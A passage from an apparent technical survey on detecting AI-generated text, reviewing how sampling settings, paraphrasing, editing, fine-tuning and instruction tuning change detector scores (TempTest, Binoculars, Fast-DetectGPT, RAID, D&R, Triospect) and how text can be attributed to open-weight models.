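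The repetition penalty is more troubling because the text stays readable. At a penalty of 1.05, the same prompt produced a plausible abstract with one invented word, "constraintigraph". But texts generated with this penalty have an unusually varied vocabulary. They averaged 428 on a measure of how many words a text runs before it starts repeating itself, compared with 95 for human texts.

These results come from one small base model, and stronger chat models may tolerate settings that ruin Llama-3.2-3B's output. *Benchmarking the Detection of LLMs-Generated Modern Chinese Poetry* (2025) used a temperature of 1.5 as its standard setting, and the models still produced poems. All its detectors except a RoBERTa classifier did worst at that temperature, improving by an average of 5.9% at 0.7 and 8.7% at zero. The RoBERTa classifier was almost unaffected. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens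 for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that, for GPT-5, existing detectors got noticeably worse on scientific abstracts as the frequency penalty rose. This penalty, like the repetition penalty, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

Milder sampling settings also affect detection. In tests by Chen and Khisti, plain log-likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.935 on OPT-2.7B's news text at a temperature of 0.7, but 0.792 with top-p at 0.96 and 0.680 with top-k at 40. On stories by GPT-5-Chat, it reached 0.670 at the same temperature and 0.573 with the same top-p. A detector's published accuracy can therefore depend heavily on a sampling setting that readers might overlook.

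In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) examined why truncation helps detection. They ran human texts through five open-weight models and counted the tokens that each truncation rule would have ruled out. Truncating at k = 10 excluded 18% of the tokens people chose, while k = 50 and p = 0.9 each excluded 8%. In a separate analysis with GPT-2 models, k = 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words but only 12% of those in function words such as "of". A typical human token is the model's first or second choice, but people occasionally choose a word the model ranks much lower.

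Simple classifiers trained on 1.86 million machine texts used only each text's average log-probability and the variety of its word sequences. Their AUROC fell from 0.988 at k = 1 to 0.924 at k = 15 as truncation loosened. Sampling rules that set a probability floor for each token allow more of the words people use. For Qwen2-7B, the loosest floor lowered the AUROC by 0.14 compared with top-p at 0.9, while for GPT2-XL some of the floors raised it. Nobody rated the quality of the text generated with these floors.

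Text that evades detection can still be poor. The least detectable settings used contrastive search, which picks from the top k tokens while penalising repetition, and brought the AUROC as low as 0.53. Human raters gave contrastive search an average of 2.30 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for human writing. Beam search, which keeps the most probable sequences and is the easiest method to detect, got 2.00.

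### TempTest: looking for the trace of the setting

Sampling settings weaken tests that ignore them, but they also leave traces in the text. *TempTest* (Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall, 2025) derives a score for detecting the trace of a low temperature. Let P(x) be the probability that the scoring model generates text x by plain sampling, and Q(x) the probability that it generates x at temperature T.

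1. At each position, the altered probability of a token is p^(1/T) / Z, where p is its original probability and Z is the sum of p^(1/T) over the whole vocabulary.
2. Multiplying over all positions gives Q(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / ε(x), where ε(x) is the product of the Z values along the text.
3. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the text comes from P or from Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from Q is Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)), which exceeds one half exactly when Q(x) is larger than P(x).
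4. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens N turns this condition into a score below zero:

TempTest(x) = (1/N) [ log ε(x) − (1/T − 1) log P(x) ]

The new quantity is ε(x). Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 at one position, and gives ten tokens 0.1 each at a second position. Picking a 0.1 token at either position adds the same surprise to the text. At a temperature of 0.5, however, the 0.1 token's probability drops to 0.012 at the first position and stays at 0.1 at the second. Picking it is therefore much stronger evidence against low-temperature sampling at the first position. Z reflects this difference, since it is 0.82 at the first position and 0.1 at the second.

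Sampling at a low temperature rescales the probabilities one token at a time, so two texts that were equally probable under plain sampling can become unequally probable. Kempton and colleagues call this effect local normalization distortion. Rescaling whole texts at once would avoid it, but no program can do so over every possible text. Kempton and Burrell (2025) develop the theory further in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*.

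The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x) divided by the text's length, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test is better at telling plain sampling from temperature sampling. Human text comes from neither process, though, and Kempton and colleagues say they have no theory for why it should be classed with plain sampling. They rely on the intuition that people don't choose words the way temperature sampling does.

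In the toy model, for T = 0.5, text sampled at that temperature scores −0.057 on average and plain samples score +0.059. The even-handed writer scores +0.174, which is correct, but the contract writer scores −0.149 and so looks like a machine at a low temperature.

TempTest is also closely related to Fast-DetectGPT, although its derivation doesn't make this obvious. As T approaches 1, log ε(x) approaches (1/T − 1) times the model's expected log-probability along the text. The score then becomes the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT with its sign flipped and multiplied by a small constant. At T = 1 exactly, every text scores zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

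### What TempTest found and what it cannot find

In the experiments, five models wrote 50-token continuations of news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories at a temperature of 0.8. When the source model scored the texts at the same temperature, TempTest averaged an AUROC of 0.945, Fast-DetectGPT 0.936 and plain log-likelihood 0.813. TempTest's lead over Fast-DetectGPT was largest on Llama-3.1-8B, where they averaged 0.892 and 0.858. The methods' results converged on longer texts. The exact scoring temperature mattered little as long as it was below 1, so an investigator could guess it.

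The choice of substitute model made more difference than the choice between TempTest and Fast-DetectGPT. On Llama's text, TempTest averaged 0.815 across four substitutes and Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.809, and three quarters of that difference came from one combination of scoring model and genre. On text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both methods scored 0.791 when GPT-Neo was the substitute. Both did worse with Llama-3.1, at 0.692 for TempTest and 0.648 for Fast-DetectGPT.

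For top-k sampling, the matching evidence is the total probability of the top k tokens at each position. The simplest check is to look for long runs of tokens that all fall in the top 50, but 61 of 500 human stories contained such a run of at least 30 tokens. Llama-3.1 wrote replacements for those passages with top-50 sampling. The total probability of the top 50 distinguished the human passages from the replacements with an AUROC of 0.695, which is modest but useful because the simple check would flag all of these passages.

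Kempton and colleagues also warn that, when they wrote, a widely used software library applied top-k sampling with k = 50 by default. At least three papers had mistakenly reported results for top-50 sampling as results for plain sampling.

Top-p sampling leaves almost no detectable distortion. If the kept tokens always added up to exactly p, the rescaling would be the same at every position and there would be no distortion. In practice the total exceeds p by varying amounts, but Kempton and colleagues could not get a usable signal from this. Plain sampling leaves no trace. Temperatures above 1 make text score as more human. On the T = 0.5 test, the toy model's text at temperature 2 averages +0.118, which looks more human than its plain samples do. The derivation does not cover repetition penalties.

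NTS, a 2026 detector described in *SPADE* (2026), uses the same idea. It scores a text at a high and a low temperature and takes the difference as its signal. Kempton and colleagues do not expect better language models to weaken TempTest, because the trace it detects comes from the sampling rather than the model's quality. They think the main threat is that temperature and top-k sampling may become less common.

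## What paraphrasing and editing do to the scores

Editing replaces tokens after the model has picked them, unlike sampling settings, which change how it picks them. The editor may be a person correcting a draft, a second model rewriting it, or a translator. Editing may preserve almost all of the meaning, but a likelihood-based score depends on the choice of words, and some or all of those choices are now the editor's.

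### Whose words the score measures

At a temperature of 0.5, the toy model picks its top token two thirds of the time, and its 100-token texts have an expected Fast-DetectGPT score of +3.3. The table gives the expected score after an editor replaces a randomly chosen share of the tokens with their own choices. The editor is either the even-handed writer or a second model that uses the top token 80% of the time.

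| Share of tokens replaced | Even-handed writer edits | Second model edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| A quarter | +1.7 | +4.0 |
| Half | 0 | +4.7 |
| All | −3.3 | +6.0 |

After a complete rewrite, the score depends only on the editor, whether a person or a model, so rewriting can make machine text look more or less machine-like. In a real text, each replaced word also changes the context the scoring model uses to predict later words, so an odd synonym can make the unedited words after it more surprising too.

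*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's content, what it says, from its expression, how it says it. If a person lightly edits a model's output, the model has still supplied the content and most of the expression, so "written by the model" is still a fair description. If a second model rewrites the output, only the content comes from the first model. Translation also replaces all of the source's words. If a model translates a person's Spanish article into English, the ideas are the person's and the English wording is the model's, so flagging the translation as model-written is correct only for the wording.

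The DetectRL benchmark, which *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) uses for its tests, includes texts of mixed authorship, where human sentences replace a quarter of the machine-written ones. In the toy example, replacing a quarter of the tokens halves the score, and the whole-text score does not show which quarter changed. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proposes setting aside the passages that look clearly human and judging the rest. This made a trained detector more robust to paraphrased, polished and back-translated text.

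Much of this editing is not meant to evade detection. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that even a template or a length requirement shapes a text before anyone writes it.

### Human text that a model has polished

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, started with 300 human texts that predate the wide use of language models. They asked five models to polish each text to varying degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major" changes and from 1% to 75% of the words. They kept only the roughly 14,700 versions that stayed close to the original in meaning.

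GLTR, which relies on token ranks, flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts. It flagged 40.9% of them after extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o, and 26.9% when the instruction was to change only 1% of the words. One reason may be that polishing removes slips. In one of the examples, GPT-4o mostly added commas and capital letters to a diary entry. A missing capital is a surprising token, so correcting a few of them could noticeably lower the text's average surprise. (Binoculars, in the experiment by Hans and colleagues, was unaffected by grammar correction of learners' essays.)

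The scores also did not measure how much a model had contributed. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts at the 1% polishing setting and 9.6% at the 75% setting. Saha and Feizi recommend reporting degrees of AI involvement instead of a yes-or-no label, but a score that barely changes with the amount of polishing can't be used to do that.

### The 2023 collapse and the search of stored outputs

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* introduces DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model trained on passages from different English translations of the same novels. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) used it to rewrite 300-token texts by three language models, then measured how many texts each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

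DetectGPT caught 70.3% of GPT-2 XL's original texts, 28.7% after the lightest rewriting and 4.6% after the heaviest. The heaviest rewriting also cut GPTZero's detection rate from 13.9% to 1.2%, and that of OpenAI's classifier, which the company later withdrew, from 21.6% to 14.8%. Even then, 94% of the texts stayed closer in meaning to the original than an average pair of human paraphrases are to each other. DetectGPT was already weak on stronger models, catching only 14.3% of OPT-13B's texts before any rewriting.

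Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that uses search instead of likelihood. The company that runs a model stores every output and searches the collection for the closest match to a suspicious text. If the match is similar enough, the company reports that its model produced the text. This works after paraphrasing because the meaning, and usually many of the words, survive. The theoretical limit on detection from Sadasivan and colleagues doesn't apply to this method, because that limit is for tests that have only the text to go on.

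With 15 million stored outputs, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages at a 1% false positive rate. With one million outputs, it had found 90.0% of the Wikipedia paraphrases, so the search gets harder as the collection grows, and a popular service would store far more than 15 million. The search found less than a quarter of the paraphrases when queries were 20 words long, and it stopped improving at about 50 words. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* cites an experiment in which repeated paraphrasing cut the accuracy of such a search by 75%, though it is unclear whether the final texts kept their original meaning.

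A match would show that the company's model had produced similar text, which would also be true if a person had pasted in their own essay for polishing. Storing every user's output raises privacy problems too. The method fails for open-weight models, because anyone can run them privately without a company seeing the output.

### RAID and its eleven edits

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, the benchmark that many of the experiments in earlier sections draw on. They took about 2,000 human documents from each of eight genres and had 11 models write a counterpart to each document from its title. The models wrote with and without random sampling and, where possible, with and without a repetition penalty. They then applied 11 kinds of edit, for a total of more than six million texts. Someone could make these edits in a single attempt without knowing anything about the detector. Most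 change surface details such as spelling, spacing, capital letters or digits. Others replace letters with look-alikes from another alphabet, insert invisible characters, swap in synonyms or paraphrase the text with DIPPER.

The table gives the percentage of machine texts that six of the 12 detectors caught at a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | Kind | No edit | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Look-alike letters |
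|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | Likelihood-based | 62.6 | 47.2 | 31.2 | 24.3 |
| Binoculars | Likelihood-based | 79.6 | 80.3 | 43.5 | 37.7 |
| RADAR | Trained against a paraphraser | 70.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 59.3 |
| RoBERTa (large) | Trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7 | 72.9 | 79.4 | 21.3 |
| GPTZero | Commercial | 66.5 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 66.2 |
| Originality | Commercial | 85.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 9.3 |

Synonym substitution hurt the likelihood-based detectors most, because a less common word lowers the probability of the text even when it fits the sentence. The trained classifiers and commercial tools did only slightly worse or improved. Dugan and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa improved because the models that made the edits date from the same period as RoBERTa and were trained on similar data, so the edited text looked more like its training examples.

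Paraphrasing with DIPPER did not affect Binoculars, though it had defeated DetectGPT a year earlier. This is probably because DetectGPT checks whether a text is more probable than its rewrites, a property that paraphrasing with another model removes, while Binoculars responds to predictable wording from almost any model, including DIPPER.

### Where robustness stands in 2026

More recent measurements confirm that paraphrasing can raise a detector's AUROC, but a higher AUROC does not mean better detection. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) applied every edit to both 720 machine texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, since people also use software to rewrite their own work. They set each threshold to flag 1% of unedited human texts.

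| Measure | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Lastde | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, no edits | 0.854 | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.752 |
| AUROC, only machine text paraphrased | 0.935 | 0.913 | 0.814 | 0.693 |
| AUROC, both paraphrased | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Machine texts caught, no edits | 74% | 69% | 41% | 21% |
| Machine texts caught, paraphrased | 68% | 59% | 18% | 6% |
| Paraphrased human texts flagged | 14% | 20% | 1% | 0% |

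The AUROC of Binoculars rose while its detection rate fell because paraphrasing made the scores of machine texts more uniform. More of them scored above a typical human text, which raised the AUROC, but fewer scored above the threshold that only 1% of human texts exceed. The last row shows that the paraphraser leaves detectable traces in any text it rewrites. Binoculars flagged 14% of human texts after DIPPER rewrote them, although the target false positive rate was 1%.

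Shill and Nandi also tested whether an investigator could use this signature by paraphrasing every suspicious text before scoring it. With five paraphrases per text, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 because paraphrasing erased much of the difference between the human and machine originals.

Synonym substitution lowered Binoculars' detection rate more than paraphrasing did, from 74% to 30%, and nobody can reverse it without the original text. Invisible characters and look-alike letters are easier to deal with because a cleaning program can remove most of them before scoring. When invisible characters were present, plain log-likelihood wrongly flagged 98% of human texts, and cleaning brought the rate back to 1%.

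The effect of a rewrite depends on the tool that performs it. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) reports that Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.79 on Reddit-style comments, which rose to 0.83 after paraphrasing by DIPPER and fell to 0.68 after paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini. Fast-DetectGPT started at 0.71 and moved to 0.81 with DIPPER and 0.59 with GPT-4o-mini. For trained classifiers, Baidya and colleagues found that one light rewrite by a small Qwen model raised the AUROC in nine of ten comparisons, while a second, heavier rewrite usually brought it below its starting point. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) also reports that rewriting Mistral's text often strengthened the machine signal.

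Tools designed to make machine text look human reduce detection accuracy much more. In the Triospect experiments, commercial rewriting services, other language models or paid editors altered text by six models. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.627, and the share of machine texts it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 81% to 31%. Binoculars' results fell by about as much.

Most of the loss came from the commercial services. Fast-DetectGPT still identified 250 texts with high accuracy after five human editors had changed more than half of the content. Accuracy was higher than the toy example would suggest for replacing half the tokens. The editors may have kept much of the model's phrasing or, as native Chinese speakers editing English, chosen common words themselves. The result may not hold for professional writers revising their own drafts.

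### Methods meant to survive editing

Triospect assumes that rewriting changes a text's expression more than its content, so it uses Fast-DetectGPT to score the original and two new versions. For the first new version, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, restates the text in plain words. For the second, it keeps the style and replaces the subject, so that a story about someone who finds a lost puppy in a park becomes one about a different person who finds a kitten in a garden. A simple statistical model fitted to labelled examples combines the three scores.

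The plain restatement contributed most of the improvement. Qwen writes all the restatements, so differences between them should come mainly from what the original texts said. After rewriting, Triospect raised the AUROC from 0.627 to 0.850 and the share of machine texts caught from 31% to 44%. It needs a scoring model, a small language model and about 20 labelled pairs of human and machine texts, but no access to the source model. Leaving the source model's texts out of the labelled examples hardly changed the results.

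Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D&R*, use no token probabilities. Their method, short for Disrupt-and-Recover, has four steps:

1. Split the text at its punctuation marks and shuffle the words within each piece.
2. Ask any language model, in a single request, to restore the original order without adding or removing words.
3. Measure how close the restored text is to the original, both in meaning and in word order.
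4. Pass these measurements to a small classifier trained on labelled human and machine texts.

One of the two measures of word order is Kendall's τ, the number of word pairs that keep their relative order minus the number that don't, divided by the total number of pairs. Five words have ten pairs, so if the model swaps two neighbouring words, τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Sun and colleagues assume that a model restores machine text more faithfully because its word order is closer to what a model would choose. Shuffling the whole text made recovery so hard that the AUROC dropped to 0.556, while shuffling only the order of the pieces made it too easy and gave 0.742.

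With the DeepSeek-V3 model restoring the text, D&R averaged an AUROC of 0.960 on the longer collections and 0.869 on the shorter ones, where Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.669 and 0.656. For four recent source models, it caught between 75% and 91% of the longer machine texts at a 1% false positive rate and 48% to 58% of the shorter ones. A local Mistral-7B did nearly as well as DeepSeek-V3. On RAID, D&R's AUROC was 0.874 without edits, 0.821 after paraphrasing and 0.814 after synonym substitution. It is less accurate on unedited text there than in its own tests, but it loses little to editing. (The "long" group, supposedly over 800 words, also includes a collection of five-sentence stories.)

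D&R and Triospect define machine text differently. In D&R's tests, Sun and colleagues made the machine examples by asking models to paraphrase human texts, so the content was human and the wording was the model's. Triospect counts a text as machine-generated if a model planned its content, even when someone else has reworded it. A student's essay polished by AI would resemble D&R's machine examples, but Triospect's definition doesn't settle whether it counts as machine text. D&R might also misclassify a well-known human text as machine-written, because a model could restore it from memory.

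Rivera Soto and colleagues tested a detector that compares a text's writing style with 100 examples from the models in question. Its AUROC was 0.98 on unedited text, 0.89 on text paraphrased by DIPPER and 0.99 on text paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini. An investigator who doesn't know the source would have to guess which models' examples to collect. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) found that every method it tested got worse as the share of paraphrased texts grew, but that adding paraphrased machine text to the examples helped considerably.

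Rivera Soto and colleagues also found a way of rewriting text that defeated every detector they tried, including the style-based one, when they judged each document on its own. Detection recovered when they judged several documents from the same source together.

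## What fine-tuning and instruction tuning do to the scores

Unlike sampling settings and editing, further training changes the model's probabilities, so the weights an investigator can download may not be the ones that wrote the text. Developers start with a base model, trained only to predict the next token in a vast collection of mostly human writing. They then usually instruction-tune it by training it on requests paired with good answers, and often by rewarding the answers people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune either version further, for example on posts from one forum.

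### Narrower, or closer to one style

Suppose instruction tuning raises the probability of the toy model's top token from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose also that someone else fine-tunes the original toy model on the even-handed writer's text, which lowers that probability to 0.417, halfway to the writer's one third. The table gives the expected Fast-DetectGPT score of 100-token texts when each of the three models scores them.

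| Who wrote the text | Original model scores | Instruction-tuned version scores | Fine-tuned version scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned version | +6.0 | 0 | +7.8 |
| Original model | 0 | −7.5 | +1.7 |
| Fine-tuned version | −1.7 | −9.6 | 0 |
| Even-handed writer | −3.3 | −11.7 | −1.7 |

All three scoring models rank the writers in the same order, but the zero point differs between them. Under the original weights, the instruction-tuned version's text is clearly distinguishable from human text, while the fine-tuned version's text falls on the human side of zero. A threshold set on the original model's output would therefore miss most of the fine-tuned text.

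Fine-tuning also halves the gap between the machine and the person. When the original model does the scoring, the AUROC against the even-handed writer falls from 0.99 to 0.89 at 100 tokens, and from 0.91 to 0.75 at 30 tokens, about the length of a short social media post. Scoring with the fine-tuned weights would not improve these figures, because the texts in the toy model differ only in their number of top tokens.

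Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much instruction tuning narrows real models. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of a model's average entropy per token, which they interpret as the number of plausible next tokens. It is 2.83 for the toy model and 1.89 for its instruction-tuned version. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuning cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

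Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model toward predictable text that the base model can already produce. When they gave a base model a short assistant-style opening, its branching factor dropped quickly. If they are right, a base model should find much of its instruction-tuned version's text predictable, at least after the opening, and should remain useful for scoring it.

### Base-model text and commercial detectors

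If detectors respond to this narrowing, they should find text from a base model harder to recognise. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* with GPTZero and Pangram, two commercial detectors that use classifiers trained on labelled text. They had base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B continue the first sentences of 256 human-written and 256 machine-written passages, then gave the detectors only the continuations.

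When the base Llama model continued human-written openings, GPTZero gave its text an average probability of 96.7% of being human, and Pangram gave it 98.8%. The instruction-tuned version's text averaged 30.3% and 17.1%. The gaps were similar for Qwen and for machine-written openings, though continuations of human-written openings scored as slightly more human.

Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors respond more to artefacts of instruction tuning and the surrounding context than to any general property of machine text. As evidence, they trained the instruction-tuned models further on educational web pages, using only next-token prediction, and the continuations regained much of their human-like rating. This could be because the extra training erased traces of instruction tuning, or because it moved the models towards the style of human web pages, as in the toy example.

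The result for the commercial detectors may also have a simpler cause. A classifier learns from the machine text it is trained on, and most people who generate text use chat models. If GPTZero and Pangram were trained on little base-model text, they would miss it for the same reason that they miss text from any unfamiliar source, and adding examples might help. Xu and colleagues leave open whether current detection methods can reliably identify text from true base models.

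### The same comparison with likelihood scores

Likelihood-based detectors have no labelled training set, so they offer a partial check on that explanation. They should also have trouble detecting plain samples from a good base model, because those samples are about as surprising as the human writing the model learned from.

Likelihood scores can still detect base-model text when the sampling strongly favors likely tokens. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Binoculars did far better on text from the base model Llama-3.2-3B with top-p at 0.9 than with top-k at 1,000. Xu and colleagues' interpretation is therefore too narrow for likelihood-based detectors, because their scores reflect a preference for likely tokens, which can come from instruction tuning or from the sampling settings.

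In a small experiment, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) compared Llama-7B with versions of it after supervised tuning and after RLHF, using 100 machine and 100 human texts per task (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*). Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC showed mixed changes as tuning proceeded.

| Task | Before tuning | After supervised tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
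| Answering technical questions | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF tends to make text more detectable because it makes answers longer and more repetitive. Only the first row supports this. One likely reason for the difference is that the instruction-following models learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, while the question-answering models learned from answers people had posted on Stack Exchange. Training on machine text would make a model's output more machine-like, and training on human text would make it less so. The instruction-following test is also a weak comparison, since its human texts were biomedical answers rather than replies to the same instructions. With so few texts, the drop from 0.91 to 0.89 could easily be chance.

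### Reading the trace of instruction tuning directly

Some detectors look for the effect of tuning. *ReMoDetect* (2024) argues that training a model to please people moves its text away from human writing, because the model learns to produce text that people prefer to what a person would normally write. Its detector is a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like a text. The researchers train it further to give machine answers higher scores than human ones.

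Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, avoid this extra training. RLHF looks for a model π that earns a high reward r without moving too far from the base model π₀, where a constant β sets the price of moving away. The best solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is a text and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

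r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

Only the ratio varies between texts, so subtracting the base model's log-likelihood from the instruction-tuned model's ranks texts in the same order as the reward would, without a separate reward model. Real tuning does not reach this ideal solution and usually involves more than RLHF, so this difference is only loosely a reward.

In the toy example, the instruction-tuned version's text scores +0.19 nats per token and the even-handed writer's text scores −0.45. The original model's own text scores −0.22, which is on the human side, so the method will probably have difficulty detecting base-model text.

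With Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, the ratio averaged 91.8 on the DetectRL benchmark, across a mixture of AUROC and F1 results, both in percent. Binoculars averaged 87.7 with the same pair, *ReMoDetect* 85.9 and log-likelihood 77.5. With a pair of Gemma models, the ratio averaged 77.1 and Binoculars 77.8. Three of the four source models were commercial assistants, so these averages give little information about text from base models.

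### Fine-tuning on social media posts

Developers usually do the instruction tuning, and many companies do it in similar ways. Others can then fine-tune the model again to produce text for a particular purpose. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) studied how this affects detection. They imagined someone who runs a campaign of fake social media accounts and takes cheap, reasonable steps to make the posts realistic, without trying to defeat detectors.

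The experiment used 11,000 human-written posts from Twitter, now X, on 11 divisive topics, all written before March 2022. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each post, and then GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters wrote a new post from the summary. Dawkins and colleagues also fine-tuned each of the four models on 800 or 2,000 unrelated posts from 2019, which took between ten minutes and three hours and cost from 3 cents to 26 dollars.

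Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's posts were much longer than people's and contained far more emojis, but both differences almost disappeared afterwards. The fine-tuned models also swore about as often as people did. They were poor at inventing links and mentions of other users, so Dawkins and colleagues removed these from all posts, reasoning that a campaign could add real ones separately. Leaving them in would have made the fine-tuned text easier to detect, by up to 8 percentage points.

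Dawkins and colleagues tested how detectable the posts were under ideal conditions by training a RoBERTa classifier on examples from the same model and the same human collection as the test posts. Its accuracy was 99.9% on posts from ordinary GPT-4o and 71.6% on posts from GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 posts. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of machine posts it caught fell from 100% to 13%. The accuracy of GPTZero, which had no such training, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

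Fine-tuning also made GPT-4o's posts harder for people to detect. When participants recruited online judged whether posts came from a person or the model, their accuracy fell from 61.2% with ordinary GPT-4o to 53.9% with the fine-tuned version. Many said they expected machine posts to be formal, grammatically correct and full of emojis, which is true of ordinary GPT-4o but not of the fine-tuned model.

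Sadasivan and colleagues drew a pessimistic conclusion from their upper limit on detection, but it depends on models moving closer to human writing, as they do when fine-tuned on human posts. The fine-tuned posts can still be distinguished from human ones, since 71.6% accuracy on a balanced test implies a total variation distance of at least 0.43 between them. However, an investigator would need thousands of labelled examples from a private model to learn the difference. Classifiers trained on posts the models wrote before fine-tuning correctly classified at most 56% of the fine-tuned posts.

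### Scoring with the parent model

The parent of a fine-tuned model is the model it started from. The provider of a closed model runs the fine-tuned version and can in principle keep a copy of it and its outputs. If the parent's weights are open, a person can download it, fine-tune it for a few cents on rented hardware and run the result privately. If they never publish the result, no one else can read its probabilities, and the parent is the closest scoring model an investigator can get.

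Dawkins and colleagues tested this substitution on their fine-tuned Llama models, whose parents were the instruction-tuned versions. They also tested sister models, which were fine-tuned from the same parent on a different number of posts. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Source model | Fast-DetectGPT: source scores | Parent scores | Sister scores | Log-likelihood: source scores | Parent scores | Sister scores |
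|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, 800 posts | 0.815 | 0.720 | 0.690 | 0.758 | 0.643 | 0.663 |
| Llama 1B, 2,000 posts | 0.772 | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 0.682 |
| Llama 8B, 800 posts | 0.810 | 0.722 | 0.738 | 0.760 | 0.663 | 0.687 |
| Llama 8B, 2,000 posts | 0.796 | 0.689 | 0.672 | 0.710 | 0.610 | 0.631 |

Scoring with the parent model instead of the exact weights lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.12, but some signal remained. With Fast-DetectGPT, the parent's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.15 higher than that of GPT-2, an unrelated and much older model.

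Fine-tuning makes log-likelihood detection worse mostly because it changes the text, rather than because the detector lacks the fine-tuned weights. Before fine-tuning, scoring the two Llama models' posts with the models that wrote them gave AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.978. Fine-tuning lowered these by 0.18 to 0.27 even when the exact source model did the scoring. At a 1% false positive rate, log-likelihood with the exact weights caught only 9% to 15% of the fine-tuned posts, and Fast-DetectGPT caught 3% to 7%, so an investigator who obtained the private model would still miss most posts when testing them one at a time.

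In Dawkins and colleagues' results, the sister did slightly better than the parent in all four log-likelihood comparisons, while the parent did better in three of the four with Fast-DetectGPT. The log-likelihood results contradict their conclusion that the parent is a better scoring model than any sister on every score. The differences are small either way, so an investigator would gain little by fine-tuning a copy of the parent to imitate the suspect's model, even with the same training posts.

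One probable reason is that fine-tuning on human posts moves the scoring model closer to both the source model and human writers, and the two effects largely cancel. Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem in experiments with DivScore, where adapting the scoring model to human text gave worse results than leaving it unchanged.

More training generally made the parent model an even weaker detector. In three of the four comparisons, its AUROC was lower for the version trained on 2,000 posts than for the one trained on 800. Dawkins and colleagues tested only light fine-tuning, two parents from one family, and short posts. Longer texts should be easier to detect.

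Averaging scores over several posts from one account would also help. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.70 on single posts rises above 0.99 for the average of 25 independent posts. That calculation assumes that every person has the same average score. In practice these averages differ, and averaging more posts does not reduce the differences, so the improvement would be smaller.

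The investigator may not know the parent model either and would have to try several candidates. A candidate that scores the text as human-like could still be the parent, because fine-tuning on human writing moves scores in that direction. Some provenance tests that do not depend on the text's average likelihood can still work after fine-tuning, and the next section covers them.

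## Attributing text to a particular open-weight model

An investigator who suspects an open-weight model can download it and compute the exact probability it assigns to a text. If there are several suspects, the simplest method is to score the text under each model and pick the one that gives it the highest probability. The two-list test of Radvand and colleagues works this way and is usually correct when one of the listed models wrote the text, but an investigator may not know whether the source is on the list.

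### The nearest candidate always wins

The writer's entropy adds the same amount to a text's average surprise under every candidate, so the comparison picks the candidate from which the writer's KL divergence is smallest. If the source is on the list and the text is a plain sample from it, that divergence is zero, and the comparison picks the source given enough text. If the source is missing, the comparison still picks the candidate most like it.

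Suppose the list contains the toy model, which gives its first token a probability of 0.5, and a rival that gives 0.5 to the second token instead. A third model that isn't on the list wrote the text, using probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each first token in the text doubles the odds in favour of the toy model, and each second token halves them. A 100-token text has on average ten more first tokens than second tokens, which gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the toy model, even though it didn't write the text. At 1,000 tokens, the odds are about 10³⁰ to 1.

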